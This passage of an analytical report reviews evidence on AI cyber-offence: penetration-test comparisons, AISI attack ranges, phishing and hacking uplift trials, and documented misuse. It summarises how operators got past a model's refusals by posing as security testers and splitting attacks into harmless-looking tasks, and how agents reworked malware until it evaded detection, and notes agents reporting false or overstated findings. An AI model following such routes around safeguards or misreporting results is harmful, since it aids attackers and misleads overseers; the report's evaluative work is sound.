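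The ten professionals together found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two of them noticed. The best agent had nine valid findings. A team of testers would therefore have been a much stronger baseline than any individual, although several runs of ARTEMIS might also have found different flaws.

The abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 variant used only GPT-5 and finished seventh. The second-placed variant cost $59 an hour, about what the average American penetration tester earns. At those rates, each valid finding in the ten scored hours cost about $66 from the second-placed variant, $30 from the cheaper one and $46 from the winning professional. These figures exclude the professional's overheads and the cost of the researcher who watched every agent session, ready to stop it.

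False alarms were the agents' clearest weakness. Two of the mixed version's 11 submissions were wrong, as were five of the GPT-5 version's. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false alarms. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had only returned it to the login page, a mistake that a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

ARTEMIS worked only through text commands, which explains several other differences. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw behind a graphical interface that ARTEMIS couldn't use properly. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals couldn't break into because their browsers wouldn't load its page.

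The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each at least once. They conclude that it had trouble recognising where to look rather than carrying out the attack. However, the trials were single attempts, and the results were inconsistent. The agent found one flaw when told only which machine to examine, but missed it when given the most detailed hint.

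### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A penetration test rewards finding many separate flaws, but an attacker usually needs one complete route to a target. AISI's ranges measure how far an AI agent gets along such a route. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, with a limit of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the range called The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (released in August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

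Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Eighteen months of new models helped far more, increasing the number of steps completed almost sixfold. But an attacker who can pay for more tokens needs no additional skill and doesn't have to wait for a better model.

The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI's researchers estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack and about six for the part the model completed. By that estimate, the model did 69% of the steps but only 43% of the work, because the remaining steps would take an expert about three times as long on average. Other accounts of the range put the full attack at about 20 hours. Both totals are estimates rather than recorded times, which is probably why they differ. The choice between them affects any estimate of how much human work a model replaces, but not the models'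 scores.

Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the attack, did so in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A later version finished in six of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI takes the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview as evidence that a model can become notably more capable without a new release. But with only ten attempts each, the later version would do at least this much better by chance nearly one time in five, even if the two were equally good.

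The results on Cooling Tower, the seven-step attack on an industrial control system, support AISI's view. The best models of early 2026 averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past the third. The later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

Both ranges simulate small, undefended networks. AISI also planted a weak route in The Last Ones for models to find. A model completes the attack by finding and following that route, which is easier than breaking into a network whose designers tried to leave no way through.

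### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to remove that advantage. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) states that the aim was to test whether a model could discover and exploit a way through a company network with no planted route. The designers worked out in advance how attackers might proceed, and experts reviewed the design's security. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review it.

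*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of the set-up. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems in three separate parts of its network. It uses a dedicated computer for the most powerful accounts, protects its internal traffic and runs automatic protection on its machines. The models could reach the network but had no login details for it. AISI gave them one objective, to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part, and no advice on how to do it.

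| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated equipment fault. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of reliability despite the small number, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

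Besides applying known techniques, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its risk framework. One criterion for that tier is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a high-level goal. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI considers its results consistent with the rating.

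GPT-5.6 Sol may have had most of the necessary skills despite its failures. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the company Irregular, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100% on shorter exercises simulating network attacks. The formula for chained steps predicts this pattern of a small gap on short tasks and a complete gap on a long one. AISI also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

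A misconfigured router in AISI's test let the models reach protected internal services directly, without first breaking into the machines at the edge of the network. They still had to obtain login details, but they effectively started inside the network. The results are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a protected network from within, but weak evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

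AISI also turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that isolates stored login secrets, because they didn't work well on simulated machines. This may have made some steps easier, since the goal was to recover an administrator's password hash. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. A larger network would have given an attacker more possible ways in but also more to search, so it isn't clear whether it would have been harder.

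AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. Testing without safeguards is still the right way to measure a model's capabilities, because attackers may find ways around them.

### Five hours against five months

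GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Several reports compare that time with the five months AISI had spent on the range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) opens with this comparison but also gives the median of 15.4 hours.

As Thesis9 points out, this compares passing the test with building it. AISI and its partners spent the five months designing, building and securing a whole company network. An attacker only has to find one way through, so even a human attacker should need far less time than the builders. The five months do show that AISI put serious effort into the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to hold for much longer.

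A fair comparison would give professional testers the same network, starting point and objective as the models. The abstract of AISI's technical report lists three models and mentions no human team. According to Zorz, AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Zero Energy therefore supports a strong claim about what the models can do and about progress since GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't measure whether they outperform professionals.

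The cost gives a rough idea of what such a comparison might show. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used, $168 buys less than three hours of a tester's time, so the model would be cheaper than a professional who needed even half a day. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks. It is less clear that the model would be faster, because the median run took about as many hours as two working days, although the model can run overnight.

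### How much the scaffold adds

The ARTEMIS study ran GPT-5 in five scaffolds on the same network. It found nothing in two of them, because one refused the task and the other stalled. It scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex (OpenAI's tool for programmers) and 19.4 in CyAgent (a simpler research scaffold). The choice of scaffold thus moved the same model from last place to the middle of the field. On Cybench, a collection of short CTF tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They explain that ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge but helps a model plan and keep track of a long job.

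Much of the benefit may have come from running longer. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS worked for the full ten hours. It also averaged almost three agents running at once. The three scores therefore reflect different amounts of work as well as different designs. An experiment with equal token budgets would separate the two, but the distinction may not matter to an attacker, because a scaffold that stops after 20 minutes can't use a larger budget.

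Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between their two versions to the models, especially to Claude Sonnet 4's greater knowledge of security. The evidence for this is thin, because the better version also used four other models as supervisors, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored only four points more than GPT-5 in CyAgent, where the comparison is direct.

The scaffold also affected whether a model would attack at all. Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused the task, while the same models did not refuse when run in ARTEMIS. At least for the models of 2025, an evaluation that recorded a refusal in one scaffold would have underestimated what a determined user could get from the model in another.

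AISI uses fairly simple scaffolds and acknowledges that better ones could improve its results. In its work on time horizons, which relies on shorter tasks, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. On the ranges, AISI found that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, and that recent models benefit most from larger budgets. A test with a small token budget therefore understates the newest models' capability most and makes progress look slower than it is.

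Tokens are now cheap enough that the budget is a minor obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens at roughly $2.30 per million, a rate at which 100 million tokens cost about $230. If a model already solves a range every time, a better scaffold can't raise its success rate and can only make it faster or cheaper to run. On harder targets, the scaffold could still decide whether the model succeeds. Better models also reduce the need for human help. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents solved hacking tasks that had defeated most people using earlier chatbots.

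### What happens when someone is watching

The ARTEMIS study used a real university network with real defences, but the university's IT staff knew about the test. They approved flagged actions that they would normally have stopped, so neither the AI agents nor the professionals had to avoid detection. This doesn't make the ranking unfair, because it applied to both groups.

AISI's first two ranges had no defences of this kind. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no human or AI to investigate warnings and shut the attacker out. A typical run would have given defenders more than 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and more than 42 to notice GPT-6 Astra. The models learned about the network by running experiments, which might well have attracted attention, but the test doesn't show how much.

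Defenders would also make repeated attempts less likely to succeed. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt, roughly the first Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones, has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. On a real network the attempts aren't independent, because staff who catch the first one will change passwords, close the way in and watch more carefully.

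The closest evidence on staying hidden comes from Irregular's shorter exercises. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the evasion score rose from 51% to 52%, while the score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. The models' ability to hide may be improving more slowly than their ability to break in. But isolated exercises can't test how a model would fare against people who adapt to what it does.

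Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". In AISI's tests, the same model took over Zero Energy, which AISI describes as a hardened network, in every completed run. The two findings are compatible if Irregular's targets had stronger protection. Zero Energy had some of its Windows security turned off, and its router let the models reach further into the network than it should have. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning in these tests, so a claim that a model can defeat hardened systems needs to come with a list of the protections that were running.

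AISI has said that it will add active defences to its ranges. The most useful version would have a professional security team respond in real time and would give the same task to professional human testers, because they also get caught. Stopping the agents in nine runs out of ten would be much less reassuring if the defenders stopped the human testers just as often.

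## Running trials with people on phishing and hacking tasks

Uplift studies measure how much better a person attacks with AI than without it. The network tests don't measure this, because they compare AI agents with professionals or with earlier models. The most reliable uplift studies are randomised trials.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people and randomly choose who gets the AI. The rest are the control group. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in skill and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

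Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can mislead if the AI isn't assigned at random. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. Experienced teams did much better with AI but less skilled teams did worse, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The contest didn't assign AI at random, so the weak teams that used it may differ in other ways from the weak teams that didn't.

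In hacking trials, participants play the attackers, and researchers record how many tasks they finish and how long they take. Participants in phishing trials are the targets. Phishing means sending a deceptive message to get someone to click a link or give up a password, and researchers usually count clicks. For ethical reasons, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) instead asked people how suspicious AI-written emails looked, which shows whether the emails are plausible but not whether people would fall for them.

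The control group's tools determine what the trial measures. A group with internet access is a fairer baseline than one with nothing, but it is getting harder to stop that group from using AI, because so much everyday software now includes it. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials in various fields, and they list this difficulty among the problems that the usual remedies don't fully solve.

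Most such trials are small. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, mostly people who were easy to recruit. With so few, chance alone can produce large differences. If a share p₁ of n₁ people succeed with AI, and a share p₀ of n₀ people succeed without it, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift is approximately

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ]

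If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true uplift. A result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level when the interval excludes zero.

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will produce a significant result if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires roughly this many people in each group:

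n = 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) ] / (p₁ − p₀)²

| True success rate without AI | True success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 54% | 16 |
| 30% | 48% | 111 |
| 50% | 60% | 384 |
| 60% | 65% | 1,466 |

Halving the effect a trial is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference in success rates. A trial with 110 participants, 55 in each group, can reliably detect only an uplift of about 27 percentage points or more when success rates are near 50%.

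### Four kinds of phishing email and 101 people

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its target. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could do the whole job, from researching each person online to writing and sending the email. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails, without mentioning phishing. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups.

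| Emails | People who clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Fully automated AI | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| AI, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The automated emails raised the click rate by 42 percentage points compared with spam, but didn't raise it compared with the experts' emails. A criminal who now sends bulk spam would therefore gain a lot by switching to the AI system, while a skilled spear phisher would fool no more people per email than before.

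The trial showed that the AI emails beat spam, with a confidence interval of 20 to 65 points for the difference. It was much too small to show that AI equals human experts, because the confidence interval for that comparison runs from 28 points worse to 27 points better. The finding that AI performed "on par" with experts therefore means only that the trial detected no difference. The researchers calculated that they needed 100 to 125 participants by assuming a large effect, which was reasonable for the comparison with spam but not for the one with experts.

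The expert baseline was also weaker than the word "expert" implies. The researchers wrote a single email, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, and sent it to everyone in that group. The AI system wrote a different email for each person, based on that person's work. The trial therefore compared personalized AI emails with a good mass email, not with emails an expert had written after researching each target.

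The journal version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), also reports that a formatting error turned a large block of text into a link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended. Without the error, the click rate for expert emails may have been nearer 38% than 54%, although with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

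### The gain is in cost

Even if AI only matches experts, it may do the job far more cheaply. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves researching four people and writing each a personalized email by hand, which took an average of 34 minutes per person. At $34.55 an hour, the average American wage they used, each email would cost almost $20. The AI system did the same work for about four cents.

However, nobody sent those handwritten emails to participants. The expert email that reached 54% was the same for every recipient, so it cost much less per person. The researchers nevertheless assumed that the expert spends half an hour on each recipient when they estimated that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. For the share of clicks that lead to a payment, they used a figure from legitimate online marketing, because no good figure exists for crime.

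The cost advantage therefore depends on how many targets there are and how much they differ. One well-chosen email can work for 25 students at little cost, but it wouldn't suit thousands of people in different jobs, and an expert would need months to write to each of them by hand. Building the AI system took about 260 hours, which the researchers value at $16,120. They estimate that an attacker would have to target between 2,800 and 46,000 people to recover that amount, depending on how many clicks earn the attacker money.

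### A trial with 7,700 university staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing baseline in a much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent test emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. Earlier trials of AI emails had reached as many as 36,699 people, but those emails weren't tailored to individuals.

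A senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote to 100 randomly chosen staff, spending five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing each email. The AI system wrote to 3,310 others, using the same kind of public information. The remaining staff received one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by AI. The table shows the uplift in both trials, with confidence intervals calculated from the published counts.

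| Trial | AI emails | Baseline | Uplift, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | personalised, 54% | adapted spam, 12% | +42 | +20 to +65 |
| Heiding and colleagues | personalised, 54% | one expert email, 54% | 0 | −28 to +27 |
| Czybik and colleagues | generic, 3.7% | generic human email, 4.1% | −0.4 | −1.6 to +0.9 |
| Czybik and colleagues | personalised, 10.4% | generic human email, 4.1% | +6 | +5 to +8 |
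| Czybik and colleagues | personalised, 10.4% | personalised human emails, 24.2% | −14 | −22 to −5 |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the personalised AI emails because it divides the clicks by emails sent. The other rates use emails delivered, and by that measure the figure is 10.4%.)

Of the two results near zero, only the larger trial's is informative, because its interval is narrow. That trial shows that generic emails by AI and by people differ by no more than about 1.5 points. The smaller trial's interval is so wide that AI could have been far better or far worse than the expert.

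AI did clearly worse than an expert who also tailored each email, but it was much cheaper. At $34.55 an hour, seven minutes of a person's time costs about $4, or roughly $17 per click. The AI emails cost under three cents each, or less than 30 cents per click. Even at the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, which Heiding and colleagues also used, the expert's emails would cost about $1.10 per click. An attacker would do better with the human expert for a hundred valuable targets, but with AI for thousands.

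In the trial by Czybik and colleagues, personalising emails with AI raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 among comparable people. They conclude that it "almost triples" the rate, but most recipients of generic emails were staff about whom the researchers had found nothing online, and these people clicked less. About 600 staff with public information also received generic emails, and their click rates averaged roughly 5% for the human-written email and 7% for the AI-written one. The estimate of 1.5 to 2 uses these rates as the baseline.

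More information about a target didn't help either. The AI emails fooled about 12% of people with a small or medium amount of public information but only 6% of those with the most. The emails to this last group reused fewer details from their profiles, which may have made them less convincing. People with a large public presence may also be more careful.

The overall click rates in the two trials, 54% and 10%, are little evidence of whether AI improved or declined. Participants in the smaller trial had signed up to receive emails, while the university in the larger trial had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. The larger trial also used small open-weight models that ran on the researchers' own computers, both to protect personal data and because a cautious attacker might do the same. When the researchers tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it wrote better profiles of the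 targets. Frontier models would probably have narrowed the gap with the human writer, but the trial doesn't show by how much.

### Early hacking trials

Hacking trials are usually much smaller than phishing trials, which can easily collect thousands of clicks, because they need volunteers who will work on hard problems for hours. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta tested whether its model Llama 3 405B helped its employees attack practice systems. Of 141 volunteers, 62 finished the study. Half of them had professional or comparable hacking experience, and the other half had technical jobs but no such experience. The researchers recorded which phases of an attack each person completed, such as exploring the network or exploiting a flaw, and how long each phase took.

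The participants first worked with only the internet and then, on a different challenge, with the model as well. Neither group did significantly better with the model. In this design, practice in the first round can look like a benefit of the model in the second, and a harder second challenge can hide a real benefit. The sample was also small. When 31 people attempt a task and about half succeed, the success rate alone is uncertain by about 18 percentage points in either direction. The trial could therefore rule out a very large benefit from the model, but not a moderate one.

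### RAND's trial with 157 people

The research institute RAND ran a larger trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, and none were expert hackers. They had eight hours to attempt three attack chains, each a series of linked hacking challenges. Half could use leading chatbots of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

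On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. The estimated effects on completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

This is not evidence that AI made no difference on the easiest chain. Suppose that 80 of the participants were novices, split equally between the groups, and that AI raised their completion rate from 30% to 48%. Suppose the other 77 were technical participants, and AI raised their rate from 60% to 65%. The group sizes and completion rates are invented, and only the differences of 18 and 5 points come from the trial.

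| Quantity (invented group sizes and rates) | Estimate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift for novices | +18 | −3 to +39 |
| Uplift for technical participants | +5 | −17 to +27 |
| Difference between the two uplifts | +13 | −17 to +43 |

The novices' interval includes zero, so the result isn't significant. But it also includes 36 points, twice the measured uplift, and most of it lies well above zero. If the true uplift were 18 points, a trial of this size would produce a significant result only about 40% of the time, so a company can't treat this result as proof of safety.

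The last row concerns the popular idea that AI helps beginners most and so narrows the gap between them and skilled people. Aguirre and colleagues call their evidence for this limited. As the calculation shows, a trial needs far more people to establish a difference between two uplifts than to establish either one, because the difference carries the uncertainty of both.

On the harder chains, counting only completed attacks was a bigger problem than sample size. If none of about 78 people with AI had finished a chain, the true completion rate for people like them would probably be below 4%. That would be meaningful evidence that 2025 chatbots didn't enable most of these people to complete a difficult attack in the time they had. But it wouldn't show whether AI brought them closer, because someone who got halfway would count as a failure, just like someone who never started.

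The researchers therefore also looked at progress within each chain, and found that novices gained most on the early questions. AI seems to have given them enough knowledge or encouragement to get started, which RAND calls "onboarding" uplift. If the finding is right, chatbots like these would mainly increase the number of people who attempt attacks, and many of those people would still get stuck later.

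Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't significant either. These figures are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI lets weaker participants finish, they will probably finish slowly and lower the AI group's average speed, so AI could speed up any given person by more than the figures show.

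Safeguards also reduced the measured uplift. Half the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore gives the right measure for ordinary users, whose models also sometimes refuse, but it underestimates the uplift for someone who uses a model without safeguards.

### The same challenges with agents

On 25 June 2026, four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a re-test in which Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. $20 would buy about 20 minutes of a professional tester's time at the $60 an hour used in the ARTEMIS study.

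The researchers wrote simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a process hung. The models were publicly available, unlike Mythos Preview at the time. RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that non-experts could not in 2025.

The models were newer than those in the trial, and they worked as agents instead of chatbots. With a chatbot, the user has to carry out the advice, read the output and report back, and a novice can fail at any of these steps. An agent runs the commands and responds to the results itself, so the user's lack of skill matters much less.

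The re-test can't separate the effect of newer models from the effect of using agents instead of chatbots. To do so, researchers would have to run the 2025 models as agents and give people the 2026 models as chatbots. Agents already existed when the trial began, and the ARTEMIS study used several that year. Some of the apparent leap in capability may therefore have been available in 2025 to attackers who used agents.

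The re-test also included no novices. RAND's researchers operated the agent, and they knew that the challenges could be solved. A beginner might give up when the agent stalls or refuses, or might not recognise a wrong answer. A simple prompt was enough, which suggests that these obstacles are small, but the re-test didn't measure what novices achieve.

In one case, a model used progress that a different model had left behind on the target system. RAND treats this as a warning about real systems that are only partly repaired after an attack. The leftover progress also made this run easier than a fresh start, so its recorded time and cost are too low. Since every challenge took less than an hour, correcting for this would hardly change the overall result.

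### How quickly a trial goes out of date

When RAND published its trial in May, the newest models in it were about nine months old, and the agents that solved every challenge had been available for weeks. A reader of the report alone would have concluded that difficult attacks were beyond nearly everyone without expert skills. That was a fair description of people using chatbots in late 2025, but by May it was a poor guide to what an attacker could do.

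Faster publication would help only partly. Recruiting people, running long sessions and analysing the results take months, and developers may update a model while the trial is under way. Paskov and colleagues say this last problem is the only one on their list specific to language models, since a drug doesn't change during a clinical trial. Researchers can use the same version of the model throughout the study, which makes the result easier to interpret but means it describes an older model by the time it is published.

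The results for the control group stay useful for longer. People without AI rarely finished RAND's harder chains in 2025, and similar people would probably struggle with them today. Researchers can therefore run a slow trial once to measure how hard the tasks are for people, then give the same tasks to each new agent within days of its release, as RAND's re-test in effect did. This method works until agents solve every task, which has now happened with these challenges, so the next set has to be harder. RAND recommends adding defenders who can detect and respond to an attack.

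Trials with people are still needed to learn what an agent's score doesn't measure, such as whether beginners give up after a refusal or whether a target believes an email. Hacking trials may also become easier to run. If 5% of novices can finish a task alone and 60% can with an agent, the formula for sample size gives about eight people per group. The formula is unreliable for groups that small, but 20 per group would be ample. RAND's trial needed many more people than it had because chatbots helped only a little. A trial of novices with agents could be small enough to finish before the next model comes out.

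## Looking for the effect in real attacks

Tests and trials measure what attackers could do with AI. Finding out what they actually do with it is harder, because they hide their methods and researchers cannot randomly assign AI access among them. The evidence consists of incidents that somebody noticed, investigated and decided to publish.

### What developers, victims and security companies can see

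Suppose N attacks take place in a year. Attackers use AI in a share a of them, and somebody recognises and reports the AI in a share d of those. The number of AI-assisted attacks on record is then

R = N × a × d

If R doubles, there may be more attacks, more attackers may have adopted AI, or investigators may have become better at spotting its use. Even an exact count of AI-assisted attacks wouldn't measure uplift, because some of them would have succeeded without AI.

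AI developers have the clearest view of what attackers ask models to do. Bengio and colleagues rely on the developers' own analyses when they state that attackers use AI in real operations. But each developer sees only its own users, and none sees an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

Victims see the results of an attack but rarely the tools. A command can look the same in a log whether a person or an AI agent issued it, and often the log no longer exists. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes malware that stayed on network devices for nearly 400 days, while organisations typically keep logs for only 90 days.

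Security companies see many victims, but they also sell protection, and worried customers buy more of it. AI developers have mixed motives because reports of misuse embarrass them but also advertise how powerful their models are. Anthropic also uses its reports to argue that defenders should adopt AI.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known account of an attack run largely by AI is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic considers the group Chinese and state-sponsored, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

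The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own and passed them to several copies of Claude. The copies scanned networks, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to attacking, and decided what to steal.

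Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the speed, number and pattern of requests, but published no calculation and didn't define a unit of work. Its two worked examples are roughly consistent with the estimate. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the working time was therefore between 1% and 14%.

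Security specialists, including Dan Tentler, were sceptical of the estimate, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Outsiders can't determine whether it is right, because Anthropic listed no technical traces, such as network addresses or malware signatures, for them to look for in their own records. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report that independent analysts found the tools unsophisticated and mostly open-source, and considered only the coordination and volume new.

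Even if the estimate is right, the share of work automated does not measure uplift. A conventional network scanner also automates nearly all the work of a scan, since a person only types one command. A better measure would be how many people the group would have needed to attack the same 30 organisations without Claude. Anthropic writes that such systems can do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers, but it gives no number for this case. It is also not known how many of 30 targets the group would normally breach.

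Claude also made the operators' work harder at times. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so people had to check its results.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. In another, a Russian espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it.

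This report is easier to check because it includes technical indicators, and Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian group's methods in July. Microsoft's account corroborates the attack, but not AI's role in it. Anthropic states that it chose the most notable cases and that they aren't typical misuse. The cases show that several kinds of attacker now work this way, but not how common it is. Anthropic's judgement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is plausible, but it is expert opinion, not the result of a comparison.

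### The 13,873 observations of misuse

Anthropic has also published a broader survey, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

Most of the activity was preparation. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network. This suggests most of these attackers used AI to speed up programming they would otherwise have done by hand or bought. However, more capable attackers may be underrepresented, because they have more reason to use models that nobody monitors.

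The researchers also gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on the attacker's apparent intent and skill, the model's ability to help, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this rise. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign around the middle of the period, then improved its classifiers and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks. If those changes caught more of the serious cases, the share of high-risk accounts would have risen even if attackers' behavior had not changed. The sample was also selective because it included only banned accounts with enough detail to map.

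The researchers' figures are shares of a selected sample, not counts of attackers, so their claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing needs other evidence. The score doesn't measure uplift, because nobody estimated what each person could have done without Claude.

The group behind the espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to how it let an agent link the steps together. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue had no category for this.

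### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells security products.

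The figure comes from 2,811 recorded attacks, of which the paper links 2,272 to "AI-enabled" groups. The paper lists eight such groups with the number of attacks by each, including 815 by LockBit, and the eight numbers add up to 2,272. So Siegel and colleagues labelled groups as AI-enabled and then counted every recorded attack by those groups, rather than examining each attack for signs of AI.

The evidence for the labels was also weak. For Akira, the group behind 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". That prediction isn't evidence that Akira used AI in 2023 or 2024. Elsewhere the paper gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both were 2017 programs that spread without AI.

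The paper circulated for months before prominent researchers attacked it. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called it "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). MIT Sloan then withdrew it. Michael Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that somebody should find a way to measure it. The school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

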